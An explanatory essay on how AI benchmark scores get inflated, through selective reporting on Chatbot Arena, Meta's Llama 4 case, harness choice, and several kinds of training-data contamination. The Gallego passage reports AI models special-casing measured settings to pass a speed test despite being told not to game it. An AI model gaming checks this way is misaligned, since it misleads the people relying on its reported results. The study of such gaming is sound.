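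A developer can also change what its staff work on, rather than only pick from existing candidates as in the best-of-100 example. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If time spent on one task makes the others harder to do, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Their examples include teachers, who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

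Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of engineering time to divide between bug fixing, which a benchmark measures, and code design, which it doesn't. Each kind of work produces a benefit equal to the square root of the weeks spent on it, so each extra week adds less than the one before. If the two benefits matter equally to users, the best division is 50 weeks each, for a total benefit of 14.1. If publicity about benchmark scores makes the developer value bug fixing twice as much as design, it will instead spend 80 weeks on bug fixing and 20 on design. The benefit from bug fixing then rises by 26%, the benefit from design falls by 37%, and the total benefit to users drops to 13.4.

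The benchmark in this example perfectly measures bug fixing and records a real improvement, but there is a loss in work that nobody scores. Manheim (2020) likewise warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that using measures to motivate people can undermine the original goal. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an important task can't be measured, an employer may do better to reward the measured task weakly or not at all. Benchmark organisers can't easily apply this advice, since they don't control how much attention customers and investors give to scores.

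The result reverses if the tasks help each other. A model that practises fixing bugs may also get better at design, so that rewarding bug fixing improves both. How far abilities transfer has to be measured, and may differ for each pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, cited by Gao and colleagues, proved that under certain conditions, continuing to optimise a proxy that leaves out something people value can lead to unlimited losses. Competition for scores is much milder, because a developer still has to sell a product that people want to use.

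### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how selection works in practice. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the scale that chess ratings also use,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

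so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions at once under anonymous names, with no obligation to publish the results. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 between January and March. Academic laboratories had none, and Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately.

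A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best is choosing the best of *n*. In a simulation of versions whose scores varied around an average of 1,200, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 raised the expected best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a higher figure, about 100 points from 10 versions. They also entered the same model twice on the real leaderboard, without telling the organisers, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

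The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. LMArena, which runs the site, also had an interest in the outcome. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it replied that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It said that the researchers' simulation reflected only the spread of scores they had chosen to put in. Its own simulation, with 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes, gave a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

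### Luck, taste and quality

The two sides were largely measuring different things. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between choosing a version that scored higher by luck and choosing one that is better. The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as votes accumulate. The note argues that finding the better version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

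The evidence supports LMArena on the question of luck. The two scores for the identical model each had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Chance alone would make two such scores differ by about 12 points on average, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. The two sides' figures are also roughly consistent. By a rough calculation, a margin of 20 points corresponds to about 1,000 votes, and with that many votes the luckiest of 27 identical versions would score a little over 20 points too high. With about 3,000 votes, it would score around 12 points too high.

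New votes don't settle the matter, however, because "better" here means better at winning votes. A version's score on Chatbot Arena combines at least three things:

score = usefulness + appeal to voters beyond usefulness + luck

Choosing the top version selects for all three, and collecting more votes removes only the luck. A version that wins because it flatters people or fills its answers with headings will keep winning with new voters. The 38-point difference between Cohere's two candidates is probably too large to be due to chance, and each candidate beat the other on some of Cohere's other benchmarks. Voters preferred the higher-scoring candidate, but whether it was the better model depends on whether pleasing voters is the target or only a proxy for something else.

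Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, also objected to LMArena's first reply, which said that it published only the score of the model a company released. He thought the reply missed the most interesting point, that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the one they released. The withdrawn scores would have helped outsiders judge how much of a winning score came from selection. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

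LMArena accepted part of this. Under a policy it published in September 2025, a score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model. Companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. The new rule deals with lucky scores, but outsiders still have no record of how many versions a company tried. Companies could also raise their scores by training on the user conversations they get from private testing.

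### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 had already shown how much a model's appeal to voters could raise its score. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, Meta said an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public.

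After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human preferences.

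LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid this, and Meta had labelled the model "experimental", as heise online notes in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not say that the score belonged to a model people couldn't download. Luck can't plausibly explain a fall from second place to 32nd. The customised version was better at winning votes, and collecting more votes would have confirmed its high score. The mistake was to treat that score as evidence about the public model. It's impossible to tell from the rankings alone how much of the difference came from style and how much from more helpful answers.

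Yann LeCun later made a broader claim as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The quoted remarks don't identify the benchmarks or the size of the effect, but using different models for different benchmarks can inflate a whole table of results without any training on test items.

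Suppose a company has five versions of a model that are equally good overall, but their scores on any single benchmark vary with a standard deviation of two points. If the company reports the best version's score for each benchmark, the scores in its table will be about 2.3 points too high on average. No single version achieves all of those scores, so customers can't buy the model the table seems to describe. Readers can detect this only if the company states which version produced each score.

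### One model and two harnesses

Selection can also raise a score without any change to the model, because a developer can try several harnesses and report the best result. For example, a hypothetical model might score 60% on a benchmark with the organisers' standard harness, but 97% with one that uses the developer's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it as it works.

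The 60% score is the one to compare with other companies' models, provided the organisers tested those with the standard harness too. The 97% score measures what the model can do with software designed for it. The 37-point difference is too large to be luck, and someone using the same features may well benefit from them. If the developer's customers get those features and the target is the performance of the whole product, the 97% score is more relevant.

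The higher score is misleading when a reader compares it with a rival's score on the standard harness, because only one company has had the chance to find a setup that suits its model. The same problem affects any table in which developers choose their own harnesses, since they have every reason to report the one that worked best. Organisers can avoid it by publishing every result with its conditions, much as Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every score.

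### When selection helps

Selecting for a score often improves the target as well. In the best-of-100 example with an error variance of 0.25, the winner's target value is almost 90% as high as that of the candidate a perfect test would have picked. A developer who picked a version at random would do much worse. How much the target improves depends on how large the error is compared with the real differences between candidates.

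Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured this for programs that run on graphics chips. Three recent models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were asked to repeatedly revise a program to make it faster, but not to game the test. Gallego kept each new version only if it scored better than the old one on a fixed group of settings, then tested the last version kept on a setting not used in the selection.

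Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 37 (70%) also ran faster on the new setting, and 16 did not. In one of those 16, a parameter equaled 2 in every measured setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a faster route for that case. The program ran eight times faster than the original on the measured settings but 10% slower on the new setting, where the parameter was 3.

Two of the 16 programs failed only because the chip was already working at its limit on the new setting, leaving no speed to gain. Four others passed because some task descriptions had accidentally revealed the new setting and the programs contained code written specifically for it. Leaving out the first two and counting these four as failures raises the failure rate from 30% to 34% (18 of 53). The experiment covers only one narrow kind of programming, but it shows that selection produced both real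 and false improvements, and that their scores looked the same until the programs were tested on a new setting.

Evidence from older image benchmarks is more encouraging. Researchers had compared models on the same public test images for years, and many suspected that the field had gradually adapted to them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, 2019) built new test sets for two of these benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

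Overfitting through repeated use of the old images probably did not cause this drop. If it had, improvements on the old images should have mostly disappeared on the new ones, but models that did better on the old images did better on the new ones by an even larger margin. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that years of selection had done little damage to the comparison between models. They tested only a narrow target, the ability to classify more images of the same kind. The models were also trained on separate, labelled image collections, so the result is weak evidence about models that learn from text gathered across the internet, where test questions may also appear.

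The size of the test helps explain the result. ImageNet researchers usually reported accuracy on 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy had a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even if chance affected each model's score independently, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would have scored only about 0.6 points too high. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, the same calculation gives about 6 points, more than the gap between many of the leading models on SWE-bench Verified.

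## How benchmark material enters training, and what it does to scores

Unlike the ImageNet models, language models learn from several kinds of data in turn. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers train it further on selected questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on graded tasks (reinforcement learning). Benchmark material can enter at any of these stages, and it doesn't have to be a copy of the test.

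| What enters training | Usually deliberate? | Do filters that compare text catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test items | No | Mostly |
| The benchmark's official training split | Yes | They could, but developers may keep it |
| Semantic duplicates of test items | No | Rarely |
| Synthetic data modelled on the benchmark | Often | Rarely |
| Other tasks of the same kind | Often | No, because nothing is copied |

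The table lists material in order of how close it is to the test, closest first, but material far down the list can raise a score as much as the test items themselves.

### Copies of the test

Test questions get into a large text collection through web pages that quote them, public datasets that include them, and synthetic data built from benchmark problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, lists all three. Developers remove the copies with a decontamination filter, which discards training documents that share too much text with benchmark questions. The K2-Horizon team checked its data against 208 benchmarks, and the filter matched at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of translated web text, the share of documents matched was 0.0002%.

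Such percentages can be misleading because benchmarks are also tiny compared with a training corpus. In MultiSynt/MT, 0.0002% was 34,969 documents, enough to contain every question in a typical benchmark many times over.

Careful teams also miss copies. The developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data, so outsiders can search it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data for its reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. The copies may explain only part of it, since the previous stage of training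 had raised the score by 10.4 points without any copies.

A model that has seen a test often enough may be able to recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this on four public base models, meaning models that have not yet had post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options and the reference answer without being given them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, including a spelling mistake from the original. Two of the other models reproduced 6.7% and 9.1%.

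To see how much the scores depended on leaked items, the researchers marked all of those items wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because it gives no credit for leaked items that a model could have solved anyway. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which is very unlikely to be a fair estimate of its ability to write short Python functions.

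Training on exact copies of test items also teaches a model more than their wording. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that when four models were deliberately trained on 100 test items, a substantial share of the gain remained after the questions were reworded. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting some test items in the training data at random and using their effect to adjust the score for exposure. This worked well in simulations, but the researchers tried it only with exact copies.

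### Practice questions from the same source

Some benchmarks come with an official training split, a set of questions intended for training. Developers can use it openly and may set their filters to keep it. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, the K2-Horizon team, for instance, counted only matches with the test questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues showed what such practice can do by dividing each of three benchmarks in half, training Olmo 3 on exact copies of one half, and testing it on both. The copied questions were different from those in the unseen half but came from the same source, so they served as a training split for that half.

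| Benchmark | Before training | Practised half, after | Unseen half, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| MBPP (basic Python tasks) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |

Training on just 125 MuSR mysteries raised the model's score on new mysteries by 21 points, almost as much as on the ones it was trained on. On MBPP, nearly all the improvement was on the tasks used in training. A likely reason is that MuSR mysteries follow a similar plan, so a method that solves one works for the rest, while each MBPP task needs a different small program.

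These figures don't isolate the effect of the questions. The training answers came from Claude Opus 4.5, and better teachers produced larger gains, so Olmo 3 may have improved partly by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The ZebraLogic result is also hard to interpret, because Olmo 3's training data already contained many of the "unseen" puzzles.

### Different words, same problem

A training example can teach a model to solve a test question without sharing the question's wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call an example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and reverses the result at the end. Olmo 3's training data contained a function that does the same job by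 calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share very little text, but a model that has learned to write one can pass the tests for the other.

Programmers often write functions like this. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier version of the study, points out that semantic duplicates can arise when people independently come up with the same thing, without anyone leaking the test.

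To find out how common they are, the researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They used a language model to convert each passage and each test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, they took 100 of the closest passages from each of five datasets. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each passage was a duplicate, and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the ones it flagged.

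The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Easier problems were more likely to have one. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR.

The MBPP result is solid, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, and it is unsurprising for exercises that a beginner could solve. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues regard it as a lower bound, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed many true duplicates. But false alarms could also make the figure too high, because every problem has 100 candidates. A judge that wrongly flagged just 1% of unrelated passages would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems, if its mistakes were independent. The researchers compared the first judge with their own labels for 190 pairs and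 put its false-alarm rate at no more than 5.5%. The second check should have removed many of these errors.

### Why filters miss them

Most filters look for shared strings of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, for example, looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

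| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13 matching words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison somewhat understates how well text filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned this data and probably removed many of the duplicates that a text filter could catch. It still shows how much can remain after a careful team has followed standard practice. Text filters also miss translated copies, so the MultiSynt/MT team filtered the English originals before translating them.

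Newer filters compare meaning. Nvidia filtered the post-training data described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) by using embeddings and a second similarity measure to find possible matches with benchmark questions, then having a language model judge each one. The filter removed 20,671 examples, which matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks Nvidia checked.

Better detection can also lead developers to remove training data that models need, at least if duplicates are defined as broadly as Spiesberger and colleagues define them. A developer who removed every example that teaches a model to flatten a list, and did the same for all the other MBPP tasks, would remove much of what a programmer needs to know. The benchmark score would come from cleaner data, but the model would be worse at programming.

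### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how semantic duplicates affect scores. Each MuSR mystery is built on a tree of facts and deductions, so they generated new stories from the same trees. Training on such stories for half of the benchmark raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66% to 86–88% on both the half it trained on and the half it didn't, about as much as training on exact copies. Training on passages that were close in topic (they had similar embeddings) but weren't duplicates made almost no difference.

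The other benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one version lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen tasks from 46.4% to 53.6%, a larger gain than exact copies produced.

Those models were trained on a high concentration of duplicates. For a more realistic test, the researchers used their estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. Then they trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on this mixture and, separately, on the clean data. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained on the clean data on 125 other mysteries, which had no duplicates in the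 mixture.

This result means that contamination can raise the score on a test item even when no version of that item is in the training data. But the word "realistic" needs some qualification. The duplication rate comes from beginners' programming tasks, which are very common, while MuSR had no natural duplicates at all. Each mystery's duplicates appeared at the estimated rate, but together they made up 5% of the training data, and an unseen mystery could benefit from all of them. For Olmo 3, the two versions were indistinguishable at the fifth pass, and part of the later gap appeared because the clean model fell from 57.4% to 51.0% on unseen mysteries by the tenth.

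The researchers call the gains shallow generalisation because they extend to new items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. Their evidence for this limit is weaker. They tested whether training on MuSR carried over to True Detective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective before training and much the same afterwards. Guessing would score about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement.

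Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger increase than on MBPP itself. The model seems to have learned something about writing short Python functions in general, an ability that users might want. The study is good evidence that duplicates can raise scores on unseen items, but it doesn't show how often the improvement is confined to one benchmark.

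### Synthetic practice tests

Developers often use language models to write training data. If they show a model some benchmark questions and ask for thousands more like them, the new questions may include none from the test but still concentrate on the kind of problem it uses. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) calls this benchmaxxing and compares it with training directly on test questions, using models of several sizes.

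To measure the effect, they defined an Inflation Score. It uses a held-out set matched to the benchmark in the capability it requires, and measures how much the added training data widens the gap between the two scores:

Inflation Score = (benchmark − held-out) with the added data − (benchmark − held-out) without it

The second bracket is needed because the held-out set may be slightly harder or easier than the benchmark. Here is an example with invented scores for four versions of a model:

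| Added training data | Benchmark | Held-out set | Gap | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| The test questions | 76 | 62 | 14 | 12 |
| Synthetic questions modelled on the benchmark | 78 | 64 | 14 | 12 |
| Varied maths problems | 71 | 69 | 2 | 0 |

Training on the synthetic questions raises the benchmark score by 18 points but the held-out score by only 6, so the other 12 points are inflation. The varied problems produce a lower benchmark score but a better model, if the held-out set is a fair measure of what users need. A developer choosing by benchmark score alone would pick the synthetic questions.

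Thankaraj and colleagues found that synthetic data modelled on a benchmark can inflate a model's score on it as much as training on the test itself. They also wrote Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps each solution's structure but changes the story around it. As an invented example, suppose a baker makes 24 rolls, sells three quarters of them and puts the rest in bags of two. In the rewritten version, a factory might make 24 valves, ship three quarters and pack the rest in crates of two. Both problems need the same calculation, 24 × ¼ ÷ 2 = 3, so a model that has learned the arithmetic should do equally well on both. The models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

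Comparing gradients detected this kind of training better than comparing embeddings, the method newer filters use, though still imperfectly. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's weights, so two examples with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways even if they are about different subjects.

The researchers then audited 46 models with publicly available weights and found patterns similar to those in their experiments. This makes it plausible that the effect occurs outside the laboratory, but the audit is weaker evidence about causes because in the experiments the researchers chose the training data and could compare each model with an otherwise identical one.

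Synthetic data based on a benchmark can also teach abilities that carry over. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues compared ten ways of generating maths problems and found that data built from GSM8K and another benchmark, MATH, could improve results on harder competition problems. A higher score after synthetic training also does not prove that the data resembled the test. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) split a synthetic dataset in two by how close its samples were to GSM8K questions and trained a separate model on each part. Both models improved on GSM8K by almost the same amount. However, the researchers measured closeness with embeddings, which Thankaraj and colleagues found less informative than gradients.

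What counts as inflation also depends on the held-out set. If Spiesberger and colleagues had used the unseen half of MuSR, the Inflation Score would have been about zero, because both halves improved by roughly 20 points. With True Detective, it would have been about 20. Using the unseen half treats skill at solving MuSR-style mysteries as the target, while using True Detective treats MuSR as a proxy for solving mysteries more generally.

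### Training on the test task

The material most distant from the benchmark consists of ordinary tasks of the same type, such as multiple-choice questions from other exams. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training "training on the test task". This includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing the pretraining mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

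Developers can also automate the choice of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 study, scored a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a small program to predict those scores, and used it to keep the top-ranked 10% of the text. This method works even if no test item enters the training data.

A decontamination filter has nothing to remove when training tasks resemble a benchmark's tasks without copying them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a training set of 1,535 tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. The tasks were compared with 3,251 benchmark items to find shared text and meaning. This check can show whether a task copies a test item, but even a set that passes will give a model practice at the kind of work that command-line benchmarks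 measure.

To estimate how much such practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models. They had noticed that developers' reports began to mention these methods in late 2023, so they divided the models at November of that year and fitted this formula:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *r* is the accuracy from guessing, *C* is the compute used in pretraining, and *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage after accounting for compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K.

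Then the researchers gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point on each benchmark.

To check the method, the researchers gave the extra training only to a group of older models. These models then led the untrained versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead that newer models had shown. The lead almost disappeared when both groups received the same training.

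Another experiment helps to rule out memorised questions as the explanation. ARC and HellaSwag are benchmarks of school science and common sense. The usual grading method checks which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options as a list. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions had not changed, so the newer models were probably just better at answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point.

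*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites an experiment by Bi and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Adding multiple-choice questions to a model's training data raised its scores on tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points but did not change its score on TriviaQA, which has no answer options.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' correction is to give every model the same, sufficient training on the task before comparing them, as they did with the 56 models. This can change which model looks best. Before the correction, the Qwen 1.5 family appeared far better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but afterwards all three followed similar trends. The correction requires access to the models' weights and suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of the training data,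 and reports that rankings on two maths benchmarks then agreed more closely.

A corrected score measures how good a model can become with practice, which is useful to someone who plans to train it further, but a customer who will use the model as it is needs to know how good it is now. The correction may also remove real differences between models. If a newer model led on GSM8K because it had learned more mathematics, giving the older models 600,000 maths problems would help them catch up in mathematics as well as in familiarity with the test. The MMLU result is easier to interpret because the experiment with and without listed options separates knowledge from skill at multiple choice. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

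### When preparation stops being legitimate

Nearly everyone agrees that developers should keep test items out of training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count only a breach of that rule as misconduct, and consider training on the test task acceptable or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. They argue that evaluators should likewise let everyone prepare and make sure that all models have had the same preparation.

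Spiesberger and colleagues raise a related objection to their own concerns. A developer may intend to include every common task in training, and if a model has been trained on everything people ask of it, its weakness on unfamiliar tasks may matter little in practice. On this view, semantic duplicates are useful training material.

On a stricter view, preparation becomes a problem once the benchmark starts to determine what the model learns. A score is supposed to indicate how well a model handles tasks that did not shape its training, and a developer can undermine this without copying any of the benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, notes that repeated testing on the same held-out data can pass information about it to the model even if none of its text enters the training data.

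*IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, reports that exact matches with its main benchmark were removed from the training data. But the model's mistakes on that benchmark guided the choice of what data to produce next, so the paper calls the benchmark a "developmental diagnostic" and doesn't claim that it is a blind test.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether a lab acted fairly from what its score means. A runner who trains at altitude breaks no rule, but a good result in Mexico City is then weaker evidence of how the runner will do at sea level. Similarly, nobody is to blame if benchmark material is duplicated in training data by accident, but it can raise a score as much as a deliberate copy.

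What a score means depends more on whether the training resembles the real work or only the test. Suppose a developer wants its model to do better on SWE-bench Verified. It could train the model on bug fixes, new features and design changes from thousands of varied projects, and users would probably benefit from much of the improvement. Or it could train the model on 50,000 small generated bug reports in the style of the benchmark's 12 Python projects. Both collections could pass a decontamination filter, and the second might well produce the higher score.

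## Whether AI labs train on benchmarks

AI labs do train on benchmark material, but the evidence is much stronger for some kinds of material than for others. Developers have said that they trained models on the practice questions that come with certain benchmarks. Copies of test items have also reached the training data of several models, though there is little public evidence that anyone put them there on purpose. Training on tasks that only resemble a benchmark's is probably far more common, and it is the hardest practice to judge, because a developer that wants its model to fix bugs will collect much the same tasks as one that wants a higher score on SWE-bench Verified.

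### What developers have documented

The clearest admission is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where OpenAI explains that it added problems from the official training splits of GSM8K and MATH to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. OpenAI held back some of the problems in those splits, and the ones it used made up a tiny fraction of the training data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K's test questions, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI advised readers to treat this result as falling between what a model would score after seeing only a few worked examples and what it would score if tuned for the benchmark. The appendix with this disclosure gives no score for a GPT-4 trained without the added problems, so readers can't tell how much of the 35-point gain came from them.

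*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Meta added the training splits of two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, during annealing. This is a late stage of pretraining in which the developer shrinks the weight updates towards zero and uses a larger share of high-quality data. The small model, with 8 billion parameters, improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the largest, with 405 billion, hardly improved. Meta concluded that the large model reasoned well enough not to need training examples from the subject, though a model that already answers most questions correctly also has less room to improve. Either way, even if we know that a lab used a benchmark's training split, we can't tell from that alone how much it raised the model's score.

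Meta said it left the training splits of common benchmarks out of its final annealing data so that the scores would measure how well Llama 3 handled unfamiliar material. That statement covers one stage of training, and benchmarks influenced other stages indirectly. Meta chose how much code, mathematics and general text to use by training small models on different mixtures and using them to predict how a large model would perform. It then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture and tested it on several key benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would count choosing data this way as training on the test task.

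OpenAI's o3 is a more disputed case. It involves ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new one. People find the puzzles easy, and two who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The organisers publish some puzzles for training and hold others back, and they report the best scores only on those held back.

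In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on a held-back set of ARC-AGI puzzles, and 88% using about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, labelled the model "tuned" and explained in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI had trained it on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it didn't know how much it had helped.

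OpenAI's comments at the time caused some confusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to say that the company had done no specific work on ARC-AGI, but part of the recording was inaudible, and one listener heard him say that OpenAI did target it. An OpenAI employee then said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the final version had received no extra training on them. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said the model had adapted to it through the public training set, which was meant for that purpose.

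The employee's account and Chollet's are compatible, because a lab can include a benchmark's practice questions in a broad training mixture without building a special version of the model for the test. OpenAI followed the rules, but o3's score was still not fairly comparable with the scores of models that had not been trained on the practice questions.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it told ARC-AGI's organisers that this was a different model from the preview and that it had not trained this one directly on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium score was 23 points below the preview's 76%. The lack of direct training may explain some of that drop, but OpenAI had also given the released model less computing and adapted it for chat. At the medium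 setting, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and counting the other seven as wrong may have lowered its score by up to seven points.

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's account of the two models. A commenter in *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold* found it suspicious, because a developer can't easily make a model unlearn something. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have added the puzzles late in the preview's training and later gone back to an earlier saved version.

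The April post says that the preview's training included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which a reader could take to include test puzzles. The December note mentions only the public training set, and the employee's comment agrees with it. OpenAI therefore acknowledged using a training split, which is much less serious than using the test.

### What insiders and reporters have said

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start his own lab, told Patel in November 2025 that evaluations influence which tasks labs train on (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was trying to explain why models that do well on hard tests can still fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

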